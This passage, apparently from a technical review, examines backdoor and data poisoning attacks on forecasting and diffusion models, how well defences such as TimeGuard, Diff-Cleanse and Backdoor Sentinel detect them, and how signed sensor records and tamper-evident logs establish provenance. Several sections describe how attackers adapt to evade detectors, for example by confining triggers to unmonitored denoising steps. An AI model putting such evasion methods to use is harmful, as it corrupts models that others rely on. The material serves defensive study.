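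But sensor readings are rarely independent. If the temperature barely changes from one minute to the next, 10,000 readings may contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. The threshold then rises to about 0.75, and the planted association falls below it and goes undetected. A new pump or a cold winter can also cause false alarms by altering hundreds of correlations at once. Mohus and colleagues warn that their remedy, making flagged pairs independent, could shrink the dataset considerably if many pairs are flagged.

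### What happens to the flagged readings

Even an accurate detector mostly flags genuine readings when poison is rare. Suppose 1% of a million readings are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the genuine ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9,500 | 500 |
| Genuine | 19,800 | 970,200 |

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flagged readings, about 32%, are poisoned. If the attacker had altered just 100 of the million readings, fewer than one flagged reading in 200 would be poisoned. This hypothetical detector also performs far better than GDN or USAD did on BackTime's data. A detector that guessed at random would flag poisoned and genuine readings at the same rate, so only 1% of the readings it flagged would be poisoned.

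Deleting every reading the detector flagged reduces the poisoned share from 1% to about 0.05% and removes less than 3% of the data. However, heatwaves, floods and cold pools are over-represented among the 19,800 genuine readings deleted, because detectors flag unusual readings.

Suppose 1,000 of the million readings are genuine flood levels, and the detector flags 600 of them. Deleting the flagged readings leaves 400 flood levels among 970,700 readings. A generator that samples from the learned distribution would produce a flood level about once in 2,400 readings instead of once in 1,000. A forecaster that gives a single answer would have fewer examples of what comes before a flood, so it would tend to predict ordinary levels when the river is about to rise. Either model might still score well when tested on a typical day.

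An attacker who wants a generator to underestimate heat doesn't have to alter any hot readings. They could add enough false stations reporting mild weather that the neighbour check deletes the real heatwave readings.

Deleting flagged readings also leaves gaps, which matter more for models trained on windows than for those trained on single readings. If a forecaster on one channel uses windows of 24 readings and the flagged readings are scattered at random, discarding every window with a gap removes about half the training examples. The loss is smaller when the flags come in runs. Filling the gaps by interpolation keeps the windows but flattens any genuine peak that the detector removed.

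Setting flagged readings aside is therefore safer than deleting them. A developer can count the floods or frosts in the flagged set and have a person check them against an independent source, such as radar or a neighbouring country's stations. Båserud and colleagues similarly want automatic checks to leave experts less data to examine, so that they have time to look closely at the extremes.

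## Can a backdoor be found or removed during or after training?

Poisoned readings that pass every check can still leave traces in how a model learns or responds to the trigger. On forecasters that give a single answer per input, one recent method removed most of a backdoor's effect during training, while methods borrowed from image classification mostly did little. For diffusion models, the evidence comes only from images. These methods would still miss an altered association, because it has no trigger.

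Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting and developed their own, TimeGuard. They tested the defences on traffic, weather and transformer readings with three forecasting models (FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM).

### What the older defences look for

Some defences search for outliers in a model's internal features, the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. The best known is spectral signatures, from 2018. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, collects the features $h_i$ of every training example, and sorts the examples by label. Within each group, the defender finds the direction $v$ along which the features vary most and scores each example by how far it lies from the group's average $\bar h$ in that direction:

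$$\text{score}_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Poisoned pictures of one class share a trigger that the genuine ones lack, so they tend to score high. The defender deletes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the model. Forecasting data has no class labels, so Nguyen and colleagues grouped windows with similar features instead. Two related methods, TED and TED++, track how an example's nearest neighbours change from one layer of the network to the next.

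Other defences use the training loss, the error that training reduces. A trigger is such an easy clue that an image classifier usually learns poisoned examples first. A method called ABL picks out examples whose loss falls unusually fast, then trains the model to unlearn them. ESTI also uses the loss to split the data into clean and suspect parts.

A developer with some trusted data can try to repair the finished model. Fine-tuning continues training on the trusted data, which in these tests was 5% of the windows. Fine-pruning first removes the parts of the network that clean inputs rarely activate, because the backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes what remains. NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model and trains a second copy to imitate the first's internal attention. IMS searches for small input changes that trigger the backdoor and for parts of the network to switch off in response.

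In PDB, the defender plants a second backdoor during training by adding a known trigger to some inputs and a known offset to their targets. Once the model is in use, the defender adds this trigger to every input and subtracts the offset from the forecast, hoping that the defender's trigger will override the attacker's.

The last family of defenses tests live inputs. STRIP mixes each input with randomly chosen clean windows and flags it if the forecast barely changes. TeCo damages the input in several ways, such as by adding noise or smoothing, and looks for uneven responses across the types of damage. IBD-PSC rescales some of the model's parameters and flags inputs whose forecasts stay unusually stable.

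### How well they work on traffic forecasts

The table shows results on PEMS03, the Californian traffic data, averaged over the three forecasters. The attack is BackTime, which inserts small triggers tuned to each moment and writes the same target pattern after each one. A higher attack error means a better defence, because the forecast is further from the attacker's pattern.

| Defence | Clean error | Attack error | Needs trusted data |
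|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 | – |
| TED | 18.6 | 14.0 | Yes |
| IMS | 18.4 | 14.4 | Yes |
| ABL | 18.8 | 14.5 | No |
| TED++ | 18.6 | 14.5 | Yes |
| Spectral signatures | 18.7 | 15.2 | No |
| ESTI | 19.2 | 15.9 | Yes |
| NAD | 18.6 | 18.2 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 18.9 | 18.2 | Yes |
| Fine-pruning | 18.7 | 19.7 | Yes |
| PDB | 19.0 | 22.4 | Yes |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 | No |

Only TimeGuard and the four methods that retrain with trusted data made much difference. The test favored PDB because the defender knew the length of the attacker's trigger. Nguyen and colleagues note that PDB does much worse without this knowledge.

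A defence can also raise attack error by ruining the model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combine both errors in one rating. If $P_0$ and $C_0$ are the attack and clean errors without a defence, and $P$ and $C$ the errors with it, the rating is

$$\tfrac12\Big[1+\Big(1-\frac{P_0}{P}\Big)-\Big(1-\frac{C_0}{C}\Big)\Big]$$

with either inner bracket set to zero if it is negative. A useless defence scores 0.5. PDB scores 0.64 and TimeGuard 0.81.

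The rating doesn't show whether a defended model forecasts well when a trigger is present. The unpoisoned forecasters that Lin and colleagues tested on PEMS03 had an attack error of about 36, although one of their three designs was different and their inputs contained no triggers. TimeGuard's 39.3 is therefore roughly what to expect from a model that never learned the pattern. Above that level, a higher attack error isn't obviously better.

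Against a simpler attack with one fixed random trigger, TimeGuard's attack error is 104.7. The forecast may be just as far from the real traffic as from the attacker's pattern, but none of the measures compares these two distances. This could happen because the trigger, as the formula defines it, replaces recent counts with values near the dataset's average. A forecaster without a backdoor would continue from those values, so the attacker would lose control of the forecast but still make it inaccurate.

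The tests on live inputs were no better than guessing under BackTime, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50 on PEMS03. TeCo had the best average AUC, 0.55 over three datasets and two attacks. Some scores were well below 0.5, which means that the test usually rated triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. STRIP, for example, scored 0.30 for random triggers in the weather data. Reversing that test would raise its score to 0.70, but a defender would have to know in advance to reverse it.

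Nguyen and colleagues also consider these tests too slow for real-time use. STRIP took 278 seconds for 200 inputs, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecasts alone. But that is only 1.4 seconds per input, and a traffic forecaster that gets new readings every five minutes would easily have time for the test if it worked.

STRIP also suits forecasting poorly. In an image classifier, a strong trigger produces the same class whatever the defender mixes into the image. BackTime's target pattern starts from the last genuine reading, so mixing in another window would shift the forecast even if the backdoor still worked.

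### Diluted signals and losses that converge

Nguyen and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. The first is that clean channels dilute the signal from the poisoned ones. BackTime alters 107 of the 358 channels in PEMS03, while a method such as spectral signatures judges a whole window at once. Suppose the poison adds 10 points to an anomaly score on only the altered channels, so the average over all channels rises by about 3 points. If an ordinary rush hour moves that average by 5, the poisoned window doesn't stand out.

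Deleting whole windows also wastes data, since each deletion would remove 251 clean channels along with the 107 poisoned ones. Because the windows overlap, a filter that finds only the window containing the complete insertion leaves six others in the training set that link the trigger to part of the pattern.

The second explanation is that poisoned windows soon have the same loss as clean ones. Nguyen and colleagues plotted both losses for FEDformer on the weather data, and the gap closed within the first few passes through the data. The plot covers only the poisoned channels, so dilution can't explain why the gap closed. They suggest that a forecaster has no shortcut that makes poisoned windows uniquely easy, because it has to produce exact values instead of choosing a class. Many of the overlapping windows also contain pieces of the poison without the full trigger, and these are hard to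 predict. BackTime tends to poison moments that are hard to predict, which may contribute too, since the pattern replaces only seven of the 12 future readings.

### How TimeGuard chooses its training data

TimeGuard evaluates each channel of each window separately. If detector 40 looks suspicious at 8:20, the forecaster can still learn to predict the other 357 detectors at that moment. Training averages the error only over the window-channel pairs in TimeGuard's current trusted set, which TimeGuard builds up in stages without verified data.

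TimeGuard begins with two tests. In the first, it briefly trains a second model to reconstruct the past half of each window from the future half. BackTime trains a forecaster to predict the pattern after the trigger, but many slightly different triggers lead to the same pattern, so the trigger is hard to reconstruct from the pattern. TimeGuard therefore keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest reconstruction error.

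The second test looks for windows that resemble one another too closely. TimeGuard computes the correlation $r$ between pairs of windows on the same channel and gives each window the score

$$S(x_i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\big(1-r(x_i,x_j)\big)$$

where the sum covers the $K$ most similar windows, 20 or 32 in the experiments. A low score means the window has many near-copies. The correlation gives most weight to readings near the boundary between past and future. A reading four steps from the boundary has a weight of 0.14, and one six steps away only 0.01. This focuses the comparison on the trigger and the start of the pattern. TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows with the highest scores.

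Only windows that pass both tests enter the first trusted set. If the tests were independent, 4% of the windows on each channel would pass both. TimeGuard trains on these for ten passes, then expands the set over another 90 passes until it contains half of all windows. At each pass, it selects the windows with the fewest near-copies, then keeps the ones with the lowest loss. For example, to build a trusted set of 4,000 windows out of 10,000, it might take the 6,000 least repetitive and keep the 4,000 that the forecaster currently predicts best.

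TimeGuard therefore treats ordinary data almost the opposite way from an anomaly detector, because it discards the most repetitive windows and considers the unusual ones. The second part of the selection may still remove a flood because it is hard to predict, even though it has few near-copies.

The theory behind the similarity test comes from a simplified forecaster that averages the outcomes of similar past windows. Suppose it has $N$ genuine windows and $k$ poisoned ones on a single channel. Let $\varepsilon$ be the greatest similarity between the triggered input and any genuine window, and let $\sigma$ measure how far the poisoned inputs typically lie from the triggered one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the forecast's distance from the attacker's target is at most

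$$\frac{N M\varepsilon}{k\,e^{-\gamma\sigma^2}}+L\sigma$$

Here $M$ limits how far genuine outcomes lie from the target, $L$ limits how fast the target changes with the input, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Both terms shrink as the poisoned windows become more alike, which suggests that a successful attack tends to leave a tight cluster. But the actual error need not rise when its upper limit does, so the result doesn't rule out a successful attack with more varied copies.

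The test also depends on the number of copies. BackTime's several hundred insertions easily provide 20 or 32 near-copies for every poisoned window. If a dozen insertions were enough to plant a backdoor, most of a poisoned window's nearest neighbours could be genuine, which would weaken the test. Delayed patterns could also weaken it, because their first readings may fall where the weights are close to zero.

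### Which parts of TimeGuard matter

Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of TimeGuard one at a time and repeated the PEMS03 test against BackTime:

| Version | Clean error | Attack error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 18.0 | 39.3 |
| Judges whole windows instead of single channels | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| No similarity test at the start | 18.4 | 38.3 |
| No backward test at the start | 18.6 | 39.6 |
| Neither test at the start | 18.3 | 38.6 |
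| Expands the trusted set by loss alone | 20.1 | 22.9 |

Judging whole windows makes the defence useless, which strongly supports the first explanation for the older methods' failures. Using similarity as well as loss in the later stage also matters a lot. Dropping both starting tests, which Nguyen and colleagues call critical, barely changes either error here. Against the random trigger, it lowers attack error from 104.7 to 91.8, still far above that of an undefended model.

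TimeGuard's advantage is less clear on other data. Its attack error against BackTime on the transformer readings is 1.44, compared with 1.42 for PDB and 0.81 without a defence. TimeGuard also raises clean error by 14% on these readings, so the claim in its paper's abstract that clean performance stays within 5% doesn't hold here. On the weather data, TimeGuard has a higher average attack error than PDB (66.5 against 56.4). But with FEDformer, plain fine-tuning on trusted data did better than TimeGuard, with a higher attack error (69.5 against 43.2) and a lower clean error. Fine-tuning hardly helped with SimpleTM. A developer who has a verified clean stretch of data should probably try fine-tuning as well, because it takes little compute and sometimes works better.

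TimeGuard made training on PEMS03 take about 58% longer but doesn't slow forecasting. It requires control of training, so it can't help a company that sends its data to a malicious training provider.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried TimeGuard on a forecaster built on a language model. Attack error rose at least 5.14-fold, while clean error changed by only 3.8%. This is encouraging for larger models but, as before, the ratio of attack errors doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts are when a trigger is present. It also scores one forecast at a time, so it can't be used to tell whether TimeGuard would remove a pattern that appears in, say, three of every ten sampled forecasts.

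An attacker who knows about TimeGuard can try to defeat both of its signals. Nguyen and colleagues modified BackTime so that its poisoned windows were easier to reconstruct backwards and less alike. Without a defence, the modified attack had an attack error of 15.3, slightly worse for the attacker than the original's 14.2. With TimeGuard, its error was 30.6, compared with 39.3 for the original, so the attacker regained some control of the forecast, but far from all of it. Varying the target pattern from copy to copy might help the attacker further, but would make the result less precise.

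### Searching a diffusion model for its trigger

A defender who receives a finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger. Entrants in a competition on forecasting models for space operations had to do this, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that the entrants received clean data and clean models of the same design, which a real defender may not have.

In 2024, reconstructing the trigger worked well on diffusion models that generate images without a caption. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) looks for backdoors like BadDiffusion's, which respond to a pattern in the starting noise. Because such a trigger always leads to the attacker's picture or to pictures of one class, Diff-Cleanse searches for a pattern that, when added to the noise, makes the outputs as similar as possible. It reports a backdoor if at least half of the generated pictures are near-copies, with a similarity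 above 0.9 as measured by an image-recognition network.

Clean models also have patterns that collapse their output, usually into random speckle or a plain black picture. Diff-Cleanse avoids these patterns by penalising pictures with extremely high or low entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are. Without this penalty, average detection accuracy against the three attacks ranged from 51% to 75%.

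With it, Jiang and colleagues reported 97% to 100% accuracy for every type of model they tested, across 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. To remove a backdoor, they deleted the 1% to 2% of the network's channels (internal parts of the model, not sensor channels) that mattered much more for triggered output than for normal output, then fine-tuned the rest. This nearly eliminated the backdoors, with a small loss of image quality. It also worked when the reconstructed trigger only weakly resembled the real one.

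Diff-Cleanse needs full access to the model's parameters. It detects backdoors without training data and can repair the model using images the model generates. But the attacks it was built for require control of training, so someone who only tampers with sensors could not carry them out.

Using the method on a generator of meter readings would also require a new definition of a meaningless output. A black picture is probably an accident of the search, but someone might want a generator to produce a flat line at zero for a household's electricity use.

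### Watching the noise predictions

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, test individual requests to diffusion models that generate images from captions. Wang and colleagues measure how much the model's noise prediction, $\hat\epsilon_t$, changes from one denoising step to the next:

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{average of }(\hat\epsilon_t-\hat\epsilon_{t-1})^2$$

For ordinary captions, the change follows a stable course, but a trigger pulls the picture towards the attacker's target and makes the change jump at some steps. The auditor first collects 500 clean captions and calculates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the change at each step. The test then flags a caption if the change exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any monitored step.

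The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5, at steps where clean predictions vary most, to 6, where they vary least. If it were 2.5 at every step, a clean caption would have about a 0.6% chance of causing a false alarm at any one step and about a 17% chance of causing at least one in 30 steps, assuming the changes follow a bell curve and the steps are independent.

| Attack | What the trigger does | Detection accuracy |
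|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Replaces the whole picture | 96% |
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | Adds a patch | 94% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | Adds a patch | 91% |
| Personalised backdoor | Replaces a dog with a toy | 75% |
| EvilEdit | Replaces a dog with a zebra | 74% |

The average accuracy is 86%, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. Half the test captions contained a trigger, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy counts both missed triggers and false alarms as errors. If the two were equally common, the test would flag about 14% of ordinary requests. The test is therefore more useful for choosing which requests to investigate than for blocking them automatically.

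The auditor doesn't need the model's parameters, but the company that runs the model has to hand over its logs of noise predictions. The baseline has to use the same guidance weight as the requests being tested, because detection got much worse when the two differed. On SDXL, a larger image model, average accuracy across four attacks fell to 79%.

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the detection method. One attacker trained the model to keep neighbouring noise predictions close together. This made the backdoor harder to detect but visibly damaged the pictures, with or without a trigger. Another confined the BadT2I backdoors to the last 40% of the noise removal, which the detector doesn't monitor, and the attack stopped working altogether. This fits the results of TEMPO-Diffusion, where triggers confined to the last half mostly failed.

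To repair the poisoned model, a language model writes 100 variations of one flagged caption, a second image model that lacks the backdoor generates images from them, and the poisoned model learns from the difference. This training covers only the steps where the anomaly appeared. Across four attacks, the share of triggered captions that produced the attacker's result fell from 85% to 1.5%, while the quality of ordinary images stayed about the same. The second model only has to behave normally on the flagged caption, and such a model is easy to find among public image models. A company whose generator is trained on data from its own turbines may have no second model to use.

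### An altered association has no trigger

In the earlier example of associative poisoning, the attacker raised the correlation between high temperature and high vibration in 10,000 machine records from 0 to 0.2. A detector that looks for triggers can't find this change, because no special input makes the model respond differently and every sample comes from the same altered distribution.

The output looks normal too. Each of the four combinations of temperature and vibration goes from 25% of the records to either 30% or 20%. Entropy, a measure of the records' variety, falls only from 2 bits to 1.97, while Diff-Cleanse detects a backdoor only when half the outputs become near-copies. No single record is strange either. Of the 3,000 records that show a hot machine with high vibration, 500 are false and 2,500 are genuine, and they are identical in these two columns. Spectral signatures and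 a loss-based test would have to score them the same, unless other columns or the order of the readings distinguished the false ones.

A test that examines only a model and its training data cannot always distinguish a correlation created by an attacker from a real one. Suppose hot machines at one plant really do vibrate more, with a correlation of 0.2, and an attacker has created the same correlation in another plant's data. The two training sets could be identical, row for row, and training would then produce the same model. The test would have to give the same result for both plants, so it would be wrong about one of them.

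In principle this argument also applies to backdoors, but it is weaker there because an odd pattern is itself evidence of poisoning. Nobody expects hundreds of traffic jams to follow exactly the same seven-step curve, whereas a modest correlation between heat and vibration is unremarkable.

The developer therefore still needs trusted data for comparison, but a small sample can be enough. With 500 independent records from before the attack, the correlation between heat and vibration would have a sampling error of about 0.045, which is small enough to easily distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from 0. Fine-tuning on the trusted sample doesn't depend on finding a trigger, so it might also pull the model back towards the true association, but Nguyen and colleagues tested it only against backdoors.

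## What can a signed record prove about a sensor reading?

Comparing suspect readings with trusted ones works only if the developer knows which ones to trust. If every sensor signs its readings, anyone can later check which device sent a value and whether somebody has changed it since. These facts are part of the data's provenance, the history of where it came from, who handled it and how they changed it. But a signature can't show that the value is true, because a thermometer that somebody has heated will still put a valid signature on the wrong temperature.

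The idea dates to 2010, when Saroiu and Wolman of Microsoft proposed trusted sensors in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*. They worried about phone users with a reason to lie, for example about where they were. Both their designs rely on a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that holds keys and signs a record of the software a machine has loaded. The first design needs no other hardware, because an isolated part of the phone reads the sensor. The second builds the security hardware into the sensor, which signs its own readings. This design is more secure but requires new sensors.

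Later evidence comes from prototypes, cameras and measurements of signing on small computers. None of these studies trained a generative model on signed readings.

### The record for one reading

Suppose a weather station on a warehouse roof measures 21.9 °C. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Station 4471 | Tells the receiver which key to check against |
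| Reading | 21.9 °C | |
| Time | 15 April, 18:42:00 | Places the reading in the series |
| Location | Warehouse roof, with coordinates | Allows comparison with neighbours |
| Firmware | Version 3.2 | Identifies the software that produced the number |
| Calibration | Offset −0.1 °C, set in February | Shows how the device corrected the raw signal |
| Counter | 90,211 | Exposes repeated or missing records |
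| Hash | 32 bytes | Changes if any field above changes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | Ties the hash to the device's key |

A hash is a short value that a program computes from data. Changing a reading from 21.9 to 16.9 produces a completely different hash. The station signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The counter guards against replay, in which an attacker resends an old record whose signature is still valid. Each record's counter must be higher than the previous record's, so the receiver would reject a loop of old values like the one Stuxnet played.

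The signature covers every field, but the station measures only some of them. A technician probably typed in the coordinates, so if someone moves the station to a sunny wall, it will keep signing the old location. Its clock may take the time from a network that an attacker controls. An attacker who changes the offset in the calibration field to +3 °C shifts every reading without touching the sensor or its firmware.

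### Keeping the key in hardware

Anyone who copies the private key can sign false readings from anywhere, so some devices keep it in a separate security chip. One such chip, the ATECC608, generates the key and signs readings internally, so the key never has to leave the chip, as *Zirah* (2026) explains. But the chip supports only certain kinds of signature. Keys for other kinds have to be stored in the device's main microcontroller, and researchers have extracted firmware from microcontrollers designed to prevent extraction.

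The security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, according to *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025). A key is even harder to protect when the attacker owns the device. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) makes this point about PCs whose users have administrator access, and it applies equally to a weather station that the attacker owns.

An attacker may not need the key, because the security chip signs whatever the device passes to it. Jang points out that cheap adapters can feed video from a computer into a phone's camera connector. The phone then signs the fake video as if its camera had recorded it. Someone could do the same to a weather station by cutting the thermometer's wire and attaching a small circuit that sends a false reading of 21.9 °C.

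*SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) protects part of this path. In the prototype, a dedicated controller reads an accelerometer and encrypts each sample before any ordinary software receives it. The processor accepts a sample only if it is unaltered and newer than the last. But Noori and Shepherd assume that nobody tampers with the movement being measured or with the wires between the accelerometer and the controller. The check uses a secret key inside the device, so an outsider can't repeat it, and the device would still have to sign the reading for the archive.

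### Which software was running

A valid signature doesn't show whether the firmware reported the sensor's reading accurately. Attestation addresses this with cryptographic evidence about the software on a device. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in January 2023, sets out a common framework for attestation.

The device gathers the evidence as it starts. A small program in permanent memory computes a hash of the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for the program that reads the thermometer. The device signs these hashes and sends them to a verifier, which compares them with reference values, usually from the manufacturer. The verifier sends the result to whoever relies on the data. A developer who wants to use the result years later has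 to store it and link it to the readings it covers.

Attestation depends on trustworthy reference values. Insiders like those the FBI suspected of reprogramming meters in Puerto Rico might be able to get altered firmware approved, or change a meter's settings without changing its firmware.

Approved firmware can also contain a flaw that lets an intruder take over after the device has started. Run-time attestation is meant to detect this by recording the path the program takes, but on small devices the recordings soon become too large to send. *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman and Kirda, 2025) cut the data sent by an average factor of 52 on a standard set of test programs.

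### A log that shows later changes

An employee with write access to the archive can't alter a signed reading without breaking its signature, but can delete it. An append-only log makes deletions visible too. A common design is the Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many records in pairs until only one is left. For four records with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, this last hash, called the root, is

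$$R=H\big(H(h_1\,\|\,h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3\,\|\,h_4)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two hashes end to end. Altering or removing any record changes $R$. To prove that the third record was in the log, the archive has to supply only $h_4$ and $H(h_1\|h_2)$, from which anyone can recompute the root. One station that reports every minute produces 525,600 records a year, and the proof for any of them needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

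Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, built such a log and processed more than 130,000 entries a second using less than 5 megabytes of memory. They tested it with artificial logs on a workstation, and a gateway would be slower. Their program found every altered entry, which is mathematically guaranteed as long as the attacker can't change the root. An employee who can edit both the archive and the stored root could alter entries without being detected, so the root should be kept somewhere else, such as with an outside auditor.

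Some logs instead chain the records together by including in each one the hash of the record before it, so one lost reading breaks the chain. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (Saito, 2025) adds a second link to an earlier record. If that link reaches back three steps, the chain survives two lost readings in a row. In simulations with 10,000 readings, extending the link beyond about ten steps brought little further benefit.

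An attacker can also poison the data by blocking readings. Someone who wants a generative model to underestimate heat could block the hottest readings before they reach the archive. The counter would reveal the gaps but not whether an attacker or a weak radio signal caused them.

### What signing costs a small device

The table gives measurements from *TBRD* (2025), which used an ESP32-S3 microcontroller, and from *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026), which used a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very small computer. The ESP32-S3 energies are the reported power multiplied by the time.

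| Device | Method | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP32-S3 | HMAC (shared secret key) | 0.01 s | 0.0013 J |
| ESP32-S3 | Elliptic-curve signature, 512-bit key | 1.2 s | 0.26 J |
| Pi Zero | Elliptic-curve signature, 256-bit key | 0.08 s | 0.026 J |
| Pi Zero | ML-DSA-44 (post-quantum) | 0.09 s | 0.032 J |
| Pi Zero | SLH-DSA-128f (post-quantum) | 1.03 s | 0.38 J |

An HMAC is a short code that the sender and receiver both compute from the message and a shared secret. It takes far less computation than a signature, but anyone who can check it can also forge it, so it can't prove a record's origin to an outsider. Post-quantum signatures are meant to withstand quantum computers, which may break today's signatures while sensors installed now are still in use.

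Two AA batteries hold roughly 25,000 joules. At 0.26 joules per signature, signing once a minute would drain them in a little over two months, even if the device did nothing else. Signing once an hour would take more than ten years to drain them, so other parts of the device would determine the battery life. The more common 256-bit key should use less energy on the same chip.

A device can sign less often by building a Merkle tree over many readings and signing only the root. Sie (2026), in *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*, calculates that signing every 116-byte record with ML-DSA-44 increases the data sent to 2,536 bytes per record, while signing once per 100 records increases it to only 140. But an intruder who takes over the device before it signs the root can still change the readings waiting there.

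Noori and Shepherd's protected path adds little delay, since a sample reaches the processor in 52 microseconds. However, each 4-byte sample becomes a 24-byte packet, and the whole system's estimated power use rises from 118 to 368 milliwatts. If the system ran continuously, the extra power alone would drain the two AA batteries in just over a day. The prototype uses a reprogrammable chip, and a purpose-built one would probably need much less power.

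### Averages, labels and camera images

A signature covers the exact data that the device signed. Once a developer averages 60 readings into an hourly value, or just converts them to Fahrenheit, the device's signature no longer matches the data. The developer's program has to sign the new value and record how it was made.

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, provides a vocabulary for this. The documentation for prov, a software library, illustrates the vocabulary's three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a reading or a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever is responsible. In the example, the hourly average is an entity derived from 60 other entities, the averaging is the activity, and the company that ran the program is the agent. The same terms can describe resampling, or a label that an annotator added.

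Anyone can use this vocabulary to write a false history, so the history also needs a signature. *Making the Telemetry Pipeline Measurable* (2026) describes a test network that attaches device identifiers and processing details to messages, and warns that these are not authenticated provenance.

To let an auditor check the average, the program can include a Merkle root of the 60 readings and a hash of its own code. The auditor can then fetch the readings, check their signatures and repeat the calculation. If the program had left out the ten coldest minutes, the auditor would find only 50 readings. If nobody keeps the original readings, the auditor can't repeat the calculation and has to trust the company's average.

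The main system for signing records of camera images comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or program attaches a signed manifest to the image, which lists what happened to the image and contains a hash of its contents (C2PA, 2025). If a developer shrinks a traffic photograph for training, the hash no longer matches, and the developer's program has to attach a new manifest that names the original as the parent. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip manifests from images.

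Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found more serious problems. An attacker can replace a manifest's trusted timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. The weather station's record avoids this flaw by including the time in the signed data. Checking whether a manufacturer has revoked a certificate is also optional. After someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid.

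### Which attacks the record would catch

The table assumes that sensors sign their own readings, receivers reject anything with an invalid signature, and somebody outside the company keeps the log's roots.

| Where false data enter | Effect of the record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Air or rain around the sensor | Misses the attack | The device signs what it measured |
| False signal inside the sensor | Misses the attack | The disturbance comes before the signature |
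| Firmware | Reveals most changes | The hash differs from the approved one |
| Network or gateway | Prevents substitution, reveals gaps | Altered values fail the check, and the counter shows missing ones |
| Archive | Reveals the attack | The root no longer matches |
| Cleaning code | Reveals the attack if someone repeats the calculation | The result differs |
| Outside data supplier | Misses anything false before the supplier signs | The signature identifies only the supplier |
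| False devices | Prevents simulated ones, misses real ones | A real device has a valid key |
| Labels | Reveals later edits, misses labels that were false from the start | The annotator signs the false label |

A signed record therefore works best against intruders in networks and archives, but the proven tampering in Colorado and Xi'an happened at the sensor. The suspected tampering in Paris would have happened there too. C2PA states that its credentials do not establish whether the information is true, and Saito notes that his method verifies the data and not the device's behaviour. A developer who exempted signed readings from the usual checks against neighbouring stations would help an attacker.

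When a network accepts anyone's devices, one user can pose as many, as Dua, Bulusu and colleagues warned early on in *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing*. Gang Wang and colleagues did this on Waze by inventing thousands of vehicles in software. A network can prevent that by accepting only keys from approved hardware. But Simon Weckert's 99 phones were real, and each could have signed its true position. Someone with money at stake could also afford seven weather stations, all with valid keys.

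Most sensors already in use have no secure hardware. A gateway can sign for them, but its signature proves only that the gateway recorded the value. Anyone who tampers with the sensor or its cable gets a valid signature on the altered reading. RFC 9334 allows one part of a machine to collect and forward evidence from the others, but each part has to produce its own evidence, which a thermometer without secure hardware can't do. A developer should therefore store which device signed each reading, so that nobody mistakes a gateway's signature for a sensor's.

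### Location and privacy

A signed series of times and places from a wearable is strong evidence of where its owner has been. Leaving the location out of the signature protects the owner's privacy by letting them delete it later, but it also lets anyone change it. Golaszewski and colleagues showed this with Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves GPS data outside the protected part of the file. They changed a photograph's location, and a C2PA-approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

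Saito's design avoids this by hashing each part of the record separately and signing all the hashes together. The owner can then withhold the location and reveal the temperature, and the signature is still valid. But hashes alone don't hide much. Between −20 and 40 °C there are only 601 possible readings in steps of 0.1 degrees, so someone who knows the other fields can hash each one and find the match. Sie's design can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing.

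With direct anonymous attestation, a device can also prove that it belongs to an approved group without identifying itself. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2024) have drafted a way to fit this method into the IETF framework. But full anonymity would also make it harder to notice that seven weather stations belong to one person.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a log that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can rewrite it. Publishing a Merkle root there gives the root a date that neither the sensor's owner nor the archive's operator can change. On an open blockchain, anyone can also submit a root, and in principle nobody can refuse it. These are advantages over a log that one company runs.

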